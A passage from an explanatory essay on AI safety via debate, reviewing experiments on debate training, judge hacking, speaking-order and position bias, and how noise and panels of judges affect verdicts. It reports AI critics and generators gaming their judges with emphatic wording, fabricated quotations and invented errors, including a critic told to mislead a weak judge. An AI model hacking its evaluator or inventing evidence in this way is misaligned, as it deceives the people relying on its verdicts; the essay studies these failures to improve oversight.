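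Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the contest, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

Some mistakes are hard to explain in 150 words, so the limits may keep a critic that has found one from making the judge see it. The limits also work only against the one bias the researchers had noticed. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

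Instructions to be fair made little difference. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "honest broker" that confirmed correct solutions and objected only to errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of their objections concerned real gaps in the reasoning. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which won a few votes but seldom a majority.

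#### Two equal solutions without an argument

In another preliminary test, the judge compared two solutions by the same model side by side, and the one it preferred received the whole reward. The rivals had the same role as well as the same weights. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. If shared tricks had cancelled out, correctness should have decided these contests.

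The design may have encouraged this. When both solutions are correct, or both are wrong, the judge still has to choose one, so it must choose on some basis other than the final answer, and training rewards the model for whatever swayed it. The same would happen in any debate where the reasons on each side are equally good. Balance therefore didn't protect this judge, but the critic seems to have helped because it told the judge what was wrong with a solution, which a rival solution doesn't do.

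#### Which skill spreads more easily

Another result bears on whether reasons or bias gain weight faster as advocates improve. The generator that learned from true answers did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones. The generators that learned from the judge showed a much smaller gap, and the difference was greater when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems.

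Kenton and colleagues suggest that an advocate can exploit one weakness in a judge on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some. If so, an advocate may need fewer examples to learn to exploit the weakness than to learn to be right. This favours the pessimistic view, at least until an opponent stops the exploit from working.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With the extra reply, the generator trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. The extra reply did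 not help when the judge was normal.

In front of the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the generator's reply, and its verdicts were more accurate.

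Both sides used tricks and the verdicts still improved, which is the closest the experiment came to the cancellation that the hopeful view predicts. But the result doesn't show that the tricks cancelled. The generator's reply may have helped by pointing out false quotations, which the judge could then check against the solution. The reply also gave the generator the last word, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from the value of what the reply said.

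Kenton and colleagues also tested what happened when they told the advocates to mislead the judge. A generator told to give wrong answers began with very low accuracy, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Apparently it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, the judge kept believing it, and the verdicts became less reliable. The generator still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

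### Better answers from less reliable verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the open model Qwen3-30B played both generator and critic, with a much smaller model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The generator's accuracy still kept rising and ended higher than that of a generator trained without a critic. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly. These results come from a single run of each version, and the model could already solve most of the problems before training.

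Training depends on differences in reward, which can remain even when the judge is heavily biased. Suppose the critic makes the judge so wary that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the generator keeps learning mathematics. Under the original proposal, developers could skip the debate after training and ask the model for its answer.

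That doesn't help someone who relies on the verdict itself. If the daughter deciding about her father's antibiotics watched a debate with a judge like this, she would learn mostly that critics tend to win. Evidence that debate training improves a model's answers is therefore only indirect evidence that a judge decides between equal advocates based on the reasons they give.

### When a stronger critic helps

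A stronger critic might find more real mistakes or only make its objections sound better. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to measure the effect of strengthening each side separately. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers imitated a stronger generator by drawing ten or more solutions and keeping the one that scored best, and a stronger critic by drawing ten critiques and keeping the most damaging.

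On programming problems, picking solutions to please the judge made them more convincing but less accurate. When an ordinary critic was added, accuracy rose instead. Replacing the ordinary critique with the most damaging one made almost no difference. Adding an ordinary reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, and picking the strongest reply added little.

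One of the group's programming examples shows how hard it is to tell better criticism from more convincing criticism. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the generator had guessed a formula that fitted the sample answer. In a weak critique, the critic tried some small cases, decided that the formula fitted those too, and insisted that it must be wrong in general. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried a network with one central point and two branches, stated that the true average was 4 steps, and pointed out that the formula gave 6, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

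The formula was wrong, but so was the critique. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the true answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a specific number that it evidently hadn't checked. A critic that made up a number to attack a correct solution might have been just as successful.

In a follow-up analysis of the same data, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking the harshest critique usually added little. This suggests that some of the benefit of extra critiques comes from reducing noise rather than from stronger opposition.

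Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while the generator learned did no better than having no critic, so they regard training both together as essential. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment chose among samples from a fixed model, separately for each question, so the generator couldn't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on others. A generator trained over a long run can do so, and a fixed critic may then fall behind. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its questions may have been too easy, or its generator under too little pressure, for a stronger critic to matter.

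#### A judge that checks what it hears

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic helps. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, and compared the judge's verdicts when a critic took part with its verdicts when the stronger model simply defended its own solution. The critic could agree with a solution if it found no fault, so these weren't strictly contests between opposed advocates.

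The critic improved the verdicts in three of the pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

In all the successful pairings, and in neither of the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In one unsuccessful pairing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, as the judge began to summarise what the advocates had said instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they show that adding an opponent can make a judge less careful.

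Even a critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones can struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of the critic with the true answers, rewarding it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. Another version, rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. In this case, the judge limited debate more than the advocates' knowledge did.

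### Earlier debates about hidden stories

The best-known experimental support for the hopeful view predates these training experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Both copies could read the story, but the judge could see only what they quoted from it.

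| Help for the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One advocate, for the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed advocates | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advocates were, for instance by having a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became less accurate when a single advocate became more persuasive, but more accurate when two copies of the same model became more persuasive together.

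They explained this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A difference in Elo rating is a difference in log-odds on another scale. They gave each model one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When a model debates its own copy, its general skill cancels, which leaves

judge's accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is the rating for the right side minus the rating for the wrong side. A gap of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Khan and colleagues found that the gap was larger for more persuasive models. In the additive model, this means that the weight of reasons grew faster than the weight of bias, which is exactly what the hopeful view needs.

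The rules of these debates helped produce this result. AI judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues limited each one to 150 words, the highest limit Kenton and colleagues later used. They also ran each AI judgement twice with the answers swapped, because AI judges favoured answers in one position. Most importantly, software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Accuracy fell when advocates could argue without quoting. It was highest when they could only quote, because arguments in their own words helped the side with the wrong answer. So the judges benefited mainly from evidence that the advocates couldn't fake, as in the economists' models of full disclosure.

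*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a similar result from training a small model instead of picking its best arguments. Training by debate made the advocates better at winning and raised the judge's accuracy by four points, but training a model to persuade without an opponent brought no such gain. The debating model came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Its success also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, much better than that of the model trained alone, which suggests that the latter had learned the quirks of one judge.

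Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of letting them answer each other:

| What the judge based its verdict on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One advocate | 68% |
| One advocate for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| One advocate for each answer, read together, with neither replying | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

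Most of the improvement came before the advocates replied to each other. This is consistent with a judge comparing the evidence on each side, but it doesn't show that opponents expose each other's tricks. A comparison can work well until the advocates learn what the judge likes, which may explain the later finding that showing a judge two solutions side by side made judge hacking worse. The mathematics model in that case had trained to win such comparisons, whereas the advocates in the side-by-side test by Arnesen and colleagues had not.

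*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI systems persuading people one at a time, gives another reason for caution about the growing gap. True claims had less of an advantage over false ones when an AI model argued for them than when a human did, and the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. There was no opponent, so this matches what Khan and colleagues found for single advocates and doesn't contradict their result for debate. But persuasive skill alone seems to reduce the advantage of truth, so any such advantage among superhuman advocates would have to come from having an opponent.

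### How far the results carry over

Debate training can fail even when the rules have a proof behind them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks up a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They started both sides from the same small language model and trained them separately on questions about long stories. The advocates settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that good incentives don't ensure that models will learn the strategy that is best in theory. They believe the problem goes beyond the size of their model, but the model had only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to play the game properly.

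All of these models fall far short of the advocates in the daughter's case. None is superhuman at persuasion, and the strongest in the training experiments are well behind the models available at the end of 2026. Nearly all the judges were also AI models, often similar to the advocates in design and training. Human judges may have different weaknesses, and they bring prior beliefs about the subject that a judge of competition mathematics doesn't have.

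The tasks also had answers that a computer could check or that readers of the story agreed on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what people want from AI is less clear-cut. For example, a programming assistant should write code that passes its tests and that others can maintain. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments on such questions.

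Remedies such as word limits are also harder to design for these questions. Researchers can check whether a limit makes verdicts more accurate in mathematics, but nobody can check this for the daughter's question. If a rule made her two advocates equally likely to win, nobody could tell whether it had corrected for her horror of letting anyone die or removed the better case's advantage.

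## The advantage of speaking last

When advocates take turns, speaking last can help for three reasons. Nobody can answer the final statement, so a false claim made there goes unrebutted (the last word). A later speaker can fit its case to what the other side has already said (adaptation). The judge may also remember the latest argument best or give it more weight (recency).

Equal skill does not remove the advantages of speaking last. If two copies of one model each spoke last in half their debates, and the last speaker always won, each copy would win half the time and the two would still count as equally skilled.

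Take adaptation. Suppose the advocate for honouring the father's signed refusal has room for one argument, either that the decision was his to make or that treatment would frighten him. The advocate for antibiotics has room for one rebuttal, and each rebuttal defeats only the argument it was written for. If the advocate for antibiotics speaks second, it always picks the right rebuttal and always wins. If both must submit their statements at the same moment, the best either can do is choose by tossing a coin, and each wins half the time. Making both advocates cleverer changes neither figure. (The critic that won almost every mathematics debate when it had no word limit could adapt and also had the last word.)

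The advantage of speaking last can grow as two equally matched advocates become more persuasive. Suppose each advocate moves the daughter 10 points toward their side on a 100-point scale, but she hears them a week apart and 60% of the first one's effect wears off in between. She ends up 6 points closer to the last speaker's side. If each advocate could move her 30 points, she would end up 18 points closer.

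### What adaptation was worth in the digit game

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits measured the benefit of adapting to an opponent's moves without the effect of recency bias. The classifier that acted as judge saw all the revealed pixels at once, so it could not favour the latest. Moving second still helped. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can always copy any strategy that would have worked for the first, by ignoring the opponent's most recent pixel and playing one step behind. The classifier ends up with the same set of pixels, so moving second is never a disadvantage, and the extra information may help.

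Another version of the game used four pixels instead of six. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit, it won if the classifier chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | The liar | Honest player wins moving first | Honest player wins moving second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | may change its lie | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | must commit | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | may change its lie | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
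| 6 | must commit | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

A committed liar could still pick the false digit that best suited the image, but it had to choose before seeing the honest player's pixels. Letting the liar choose afterwards lowered the honest player's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. In the worst case, with four pixels and an adaptable liar moving last, the honest player won 51.0% of games, barely above the classifier's 48.2% accuracy on four random pixels.

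Commitment also removed most of the order effect with both four and six pixels. It barely hinders an honest advocate, because the truth stays the same whatever the opponent says. The daughter could use the same rule by having each advocate state its answer and main grounds before hearing the other. On her question, though, both sides might have honest reasons to change emphasis halfway through, so the rule could restrict honest advocates too.

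The copying argument also works only if the judge ignores speaking order. In a spoken debate, the second speaker can pretend not to have heard the first, but the judge has heard the first speech and may already have made up her mind.

### Which speaker judges favour

Political scientists have found that when people hear arguments at different times, the most recent one usually has more influence. Chong and Druckman's earlier experiments had found that strong opposing frames offset each other when people read them together. In 2010 they studied frames that people encountered in separate periods. They concluded, as quoted in Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), that earlier arguments become harder to recall, so people typically give more weight to the most recent message. Other experiments and studies of elections have had similar results.

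However, the pattern depended on how people process information. Forgetting the reasons for a verdict may have little effect on a listener who keeps a running verdict, while one who forms an opinion from memory will rely on whatever they still remember. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects* reports a later experiment in which people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tended to defend them against later replies, at least under some conditions, so an advocate facing such a judge would rather speak first.

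In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgements where the researchers had not manipulated bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. On the log-odds scale, 63% is +0.53 and 41% is −0.36. Their midpoint, +0.08, measures the advantage of being right. Half the distance between them, 0.45, measures the advantage of speaking first, which was more than five times as large.

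#### AI judges and the second speaker

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the opposite order effect with an AI judge. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The debates were either *sequential*, where the second speaker read the first speaker's statement before replying, or *simultaneous*, where both wrote each round's statement without seeing the other's.

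Each of the six pairings of models produced 290 sequential debates, so if speaking order had no effect, the second speaker should have won about 145. In five pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain.

Some of that advantage may have come from the side the second speaker defended rather than from speaking last. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's own beliefs. Models often switched sides to please this imaginary judge, leaving the other side to the second speaker. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not take on the described role, so the first speaker may have repeatedly chosen the side that the real judge liked less. Alternating which model spoke first would not remove this problem, because the first speaker would still choose the sides.

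The simultaneous debates give cleaner evidence, because every model argued both sides of every question. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they had earlier said they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the models' beliefs, it rated those that went against them as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people. Another possibility is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs and favoured that side however well anyone argued for it. It chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whoever was debating, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal.

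The format also changed how evenly matched the debaters were. Their ratings imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 58% of simultaneous debates but only 49% of sequential ones.

#### The place on the page

Even when neither advocate can adapt to the other's argument, the judge has to read one argument first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges read the same simultaneous arguments in both orders. A judge from the Gemma family was 77.0% accurate before the debate. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when the correct argument came first and fell to 29.3% when the correct argument came second. Judges from the Qwen and Llama families showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed none.

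*Position bias* of this kind varies widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 AI judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, a 69 to 31 split. Two of the judges were off by more than 10 points but almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again, so rerunning the same comparison would have made them look reliable.

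A judge's bias also varies from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in that test. But when it compared article summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its answer depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge reversed about 9% of its verdicts in each of two studies when the order changed. It leaned towards the second statement in one study and showed little preference for either position in the other.

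Order matters most when a judge can't tell which side is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it did, about what coin tosses would achieve. The log-odds scale implies a similar pattern. If going first adds 0.5 to an advocate's log-odds of winning and going second subtracts 0.5, an evenly matched advocate wins 62% of the time going first and 38% going second, while one that would otherwise win 95% of the time wins 97% and 92%. So if superhuman advocates make both cases look equally good, as the pessimistic view predicts, even a mild preference for one speaking position would decide a large share of verdicts.

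### When order changes how much comes out

Speaking order can also affect what the advocates choose to reveal, even if the judge reasons perfectly. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) studies advisers who take turns requesting tests, each seeing which tests the others have already requested. As in the prosecutor's case, the results are always truthful.

In their main example, adding an adviser can help or hurt depending on its place in the order. Suppose the judge starts out 80% sure of a claim. The first adviser, working alone, would order a test with a 60% chance of making her certain that the claim is true and a 40% chance of leaving her only 50% sure. The second adviser has different but not opposite interests. Whenever her belief falls between zero and two thirds, this adviser will order a further test that moves it to one of those two values.

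If the second adviser goes last, the first can no longer leave the judge's belief at 50%, because the second would then provide information that changes it. The first adviser leaves it at two thirds instead, and the judge becomes certain only 40% of the time, less often than with one adviser. If the second adviser goes first, the other will exploit any remaining doubt in the way that suits the second adviser least, so the second adviser reveals everything and the judge always learns the truth.

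Li and Norman prove that when a question has two possible answers, advisers who take turns choosing tests never reveal more than advisers who choose simultaneously, provided they don't randomise and can coordinate their tests with the others' in any way they like. The last adviser prefers taking turns because it can add to the others' tests and nobody can add anything after it.

In theory, debate largely avoids this problem. Li and Norman show that the judge learns the whole truth, whatever order the advisers speak in, if at least one adviser prefers full disclosure whenever the judge is in doubt. When one side's gain is the other's loss, any doubt that helps one advocate hurts the other, so one of them wants it cleared up unless neither cares. Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, likewise proves that full disclosure is always a possible equilibrium when advisers with exactly opposed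 interests take turns.

The order effects in the experiments must therefore come from things that these models leave out, such as claims nobody can check, limits on length and judges who read some parts more carefully than others. Similarly, in Li and Norman's model, letting an adviser speak twice is almost never useful, because the adviser can reveal everything in one turn. They conclude that courts must have other reasons for allowing repeated replies, such as limits on how much one argument can convey or differences in what each side knows.

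### Measuring an order effect and removing it

Suppose the daughter has an AI model stand in for her and runs 200 debates about her father, 100 in each order. The advocate for antibiotics wins 70% of the debates when it speaks last and 50% when it speaks first. The other side wins 50% speaking last and 30% speaking first, so the order effect is 20 points for both. A gap this wide would seldom arise by chance with 100 debates in each order, but it easily could with 20.

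She can't tell from the gap alone which advantage produced it. If it shrinks when both advocates must commit to their main grounds in advance, adaptation was part of the cause. If it shrinks when the judge rereads the whole transcript before deciding, recency probably contributed. She could also let the first speaker add a short reply, but then that advocate would have the last word.

Irving and colleagues proposed three remedies. The most thorough is to have both advocates make each statement at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, so that neither can adapt to the other within a round or have the last word to itself. However, both final statements go unanswered, so each side can save its worst falsehood for the end. Competitive debaters deal with this by banning new arguments from the closing speeches. Position bias remains, but it is easy to check because the statements in a round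 don't reply to each other, so the judge can read them in either order. Carro and colleagues point out that swapping the order in a sequential transcript would turn it into nonsense. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous debates may be noisier and harder for models to learn. In the coin toss between two arguments, for example, the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

Their second remedy is to hold two debates, so that each advocate goes first once, and ask which did better overall. This doubles the judge's reading. The third is a handicap, an idea from Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points, called *komi*. In the daughter's test, the two win rates are +0.85 and 0 in log-odds, so if the order effect is the same for both sides, a handicap of 0.42 against the last speaker would cancel it. This requires a judge who gives scores and not just verdicts, and an order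 effect that stays the same from one question to the next. The AI judges that changed their leanings between tasks suggest it may not.

The usual practice is to average over both speaking orders, which stops either side from benefiting from a fixed position bias but can't restore the accuracy lost to that bias. The Gemma judge's accuracy averaged 62% over the two orders, compared with 77% before it heard any debate. The human judges who favoured the first speaker averaged 52%.

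It can also leave one side with an advantage. Averaging cancels the order effect only if speaking last is worth the same to both advocates, and the daughter's two results can't establish that. All three explanations below, with values in log-odds, predict exactly 70% and 50%:

| Value of speaking last to the advocate for antibiotics | Value of speaking last to the advocate for the document | Chance that antibiotics win if neither speaks last |
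|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |

The average is 60% in every row, but only the first row's average matches the contest without an order effect. The second row is quite plausible here. A description of her father struggling for breath may be overwhelming if nobody answers it and much weaker after a calm reply, whereas a signed page carries about the same weight whenever someone produces it.

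A larger difference between what the two advocates gain by speaking last can change the winner. Suppose antibiotics would win 38% of debates in which neither side spoke last, and that speaking last adds 2 to the log-odds of winning for their advocate but only 0.5 for its opponent. Antibiotics then win 82% of the debates in which their advocate speaks last and 27% of those in which the opponent does, an average of 54%. Simultaneous debates could reveal the problem, because antibiotics would win closer to 38% of them, but only if the description of her father's breathing appeared early enough for the other advocate to answer it.

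## Chance in close contests and what panels of judges can remove

The closer two competitors are in skill, the more their results depend on luck. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the *paradox of skill*, which he defined in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton as the tendency of luck to become more important as skill improves. Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012) gives his example of the men's Olympic marathon. Between 1932 and 2008, the winning time fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between the winner and 20th place shrank from 40 minutes to nine. A blister that slowed a runner by two minutes would therefore have affected his place far more in 2008 than in 1932.

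*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) turns Mauboussin's idea into a formula. Luck's share is the fraction of the variance in results that remains once everyone's skill is known. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent influences add up, so

luck's share = luck² ÷ (skill gap² + luck²)

where both terms are standard deviations. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1. If the skill gaps between opponents have a standard deviation of 2, luck accounts for 1/5 of the variance, or 20%. If the gaps shrink to 0.2, its share rises to 1/1.04, or 96%. The amount of luck is the same in both cases.

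Two copies of one AI model have no skill gap at all, which might seem to leave everything to luck. *Ludometrics* (2018) even defines luck in a way that implies this, as how little one learns about the results of a game from knowing who is playing. Neither copy wins more often than the other, so by that definition their debates are pure luck. Yet the same side might win every time because it has the better case. Marathon runners have no sides to argue, and a debate has sources of variation that a race lacks. If reasons, bias and luck each vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 1, the shares are:

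| Source of variation | Share when skill gaps have a spread of 2 | Share when skill gaps have a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | 57% | 1% |
| Reasons | 14% | 33% |
| Bias | 14% | 33% |
| Luck | 14% | 33% |

Matching the advocates more than doubles luck's share here, but it also more than doubles the share due to reasons. Luck would dominate only if the two cases also differed less in how strong they look, which could happen if superhuman advocates can make any case look good. With a spread of 0.2 for reasons and an unbiased judge, luck's share would be 93%.

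### Perfect play and forced verdicts

The paradox of skill assumes that luck stays the same size while skill gaps shrink. But much of the luck in games comes from the players, such as when a tired chess master overlooks a fork, and better players make fewer of these mistakes. If skill gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the standard deviation of luck falls from 1 to 0.1, luck's share of the variance in results drops from 96% to 20%.

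Perfect advocates would make no mistakes. In Kovařík and Carey's model, advocates who take turns know everything said so far, so perfect ones can work out where the debate will lead. If the judge is also consistent, the same side can win every time. Extra skill would then make results more predictable, contrary to what the marathon suggests.

Some chance would still remain. Advocates who must speak simultaneously may need to choose their arguments at random, and the result then depends on which strategy meets which, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) separates this kind of uncertainty from both skill and chance events such as dice rolls. The judge may also be inconsistent, and the daughter could judge badly on a given night even if both advocates were perfect.

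A predictable verdict can still rest on almost nothing, because a debate can't end in a draw. Under Kovařík and Carey's rules, the answer whose advocate has the higher score becomes the outcome, however small the margin, and a random choice settles exact ties. Suppose one side has a lead of 0.01 in the judge's mind, perhaps because she slightly prefers its wording:

| Noise in the judge's final leaning (standard deviation) | Chance that the leading side wins |
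|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.01 | 84% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

When a debate is close, reducing noise makes the side with the better wording win almost every time instead of about half the time. Someone who reran the debate a hundred times and got the same winner each time might conclude that the case was overwhelming, even if the lead was small. They would need to ask the judge how large the lead was. Kovařík and Carey mention that designers could also let the judge set aside an uninformative debate, which amounts to allowing a draw.

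Advocates can also influence how much noise there is. Kovařík and Carey point out that a losing debater might deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more variable, as human Go players do when they are behind. An advocate that trails by 1 when the noise is 0.5 has a 2% chance of winning. If it can confuse the judge enough to raise the noise to 2, its chance rises to 31%. The leading advocate will try to keep the debate simple. If confusing a judge is easier than clearing up the confusion, the losing side benefits when the advocates are equally skilled, and each side's chance of winning moves closer to 50%.

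### Separating chance from a judge's own bias

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the *noise audit*, which measures how much judgements vary by having several people independently judge the same cases. The book divides the differences into three parts. *Level noise* comes from some judges being harsher than others across all cases. *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, such as a judge who is usually harsh but lenient with young offenders. *Occasion noise* comes from passing influences such as mood or tiredness.

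The book counts all three as noise because a defendant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case can't predict them. Once the judge is known, the first two are that judge's bias. If the daughter is the only judge, her horror of letting anyone die pushes every verdict in the same direction. If an official instead picks a judge at random from the whole town, that horror becomes one source of chance in the verdict.

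Changing one thing at a time shows where the variation in debate verdicts comes from:

| What changes | What stays the same | What different verdicts would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The day of reading | Judge and transcript | Occasion noise |
| The debate, which the advocates hold again | Judge and question | Occasion noise, plus chance in what the advocates say |
| Which model argues which side | Judge and question | Differences between the models, as well as the chance above |
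| The judge | Transcript | Lasting differences between judges, plus occasion noise |

Suppose three relatives each judge the father's case ten times, with enough time in between to forget their earlier verdicts. If they choose antibiotics nine, five and one times, the verdict depends mostly on who is judging. If each chooses antibiotics five times, the verdict varies from one occasion to the next, whoever is judging. In both situations, a single verdict from a randomly chosen relative is equally likely to go either way, so distinguishing them requires repeated verdicts from each relative.

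If all three judges choose antibiotics nine times, the audit finds little noise of any kind. They may all have recognised the better case, or they may all share the daughter's horror of letting anyone die. Measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an audit is useful for questions like this one, but for the same reason it can't detect a bias that every judge shares.

The book's error equation makes the same point with numbers:

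average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the best estimate from the evidence is that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, but judges' estimates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average squared error is 20² + 10², or 500. Averaging the estimates of a great many such judges removes the 100 that comes from noise and leaves the 400 that comes from bias.

### What a majority can correct

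Suppose a panel of seven judges decides a debate by majority vote. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority (at least four judges) has a 71% chance of being right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, that chance falls to 29%.

| Judges on the panel | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
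|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A panel strengthens whatever tendency its members have. Fairly accurate judges are very accurate as a panel, fairly inaccurate ones are very inaccurate, and judges who are each right exactly half the time do no better together than alone.

Panels can cancel individual biases as well as passing moods, as long as the biases point in different directions. Someone who can't bear to let a patient die may sit beside someone who can't bear to see a patient kept alive against his wishes. (They may also disagree because they value different things, which isn't necessarily an error.)

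The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard theory assumes independent judges whose votes carry information about the truth. Under those conditions, each extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. Human judges who share a culture and read the same transcript may be far from independent.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

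Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for judges whose errors overlap. Let ε be each judge's chance of error, K the number of judges, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. The share of the panel that gets a case wrong then has a variance of

ε(1−ε)[1 + (K−1)ρ] ÷ K

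Each judge's own variation contributes ε(1−ε)/K² to the variance, so the K judges together contribute ε(1−ε)/K, which shrinks as the panel grows. But each judge is also correlated with the K−1 others, and the number of these correlations grows almost as fast as K². Their total contribution therefore approaches ε(1−ε)ρ, and adding judges cannot bring the variance below that.

Here is the variance for judges who are wrong 40% of the time:

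| Judges | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
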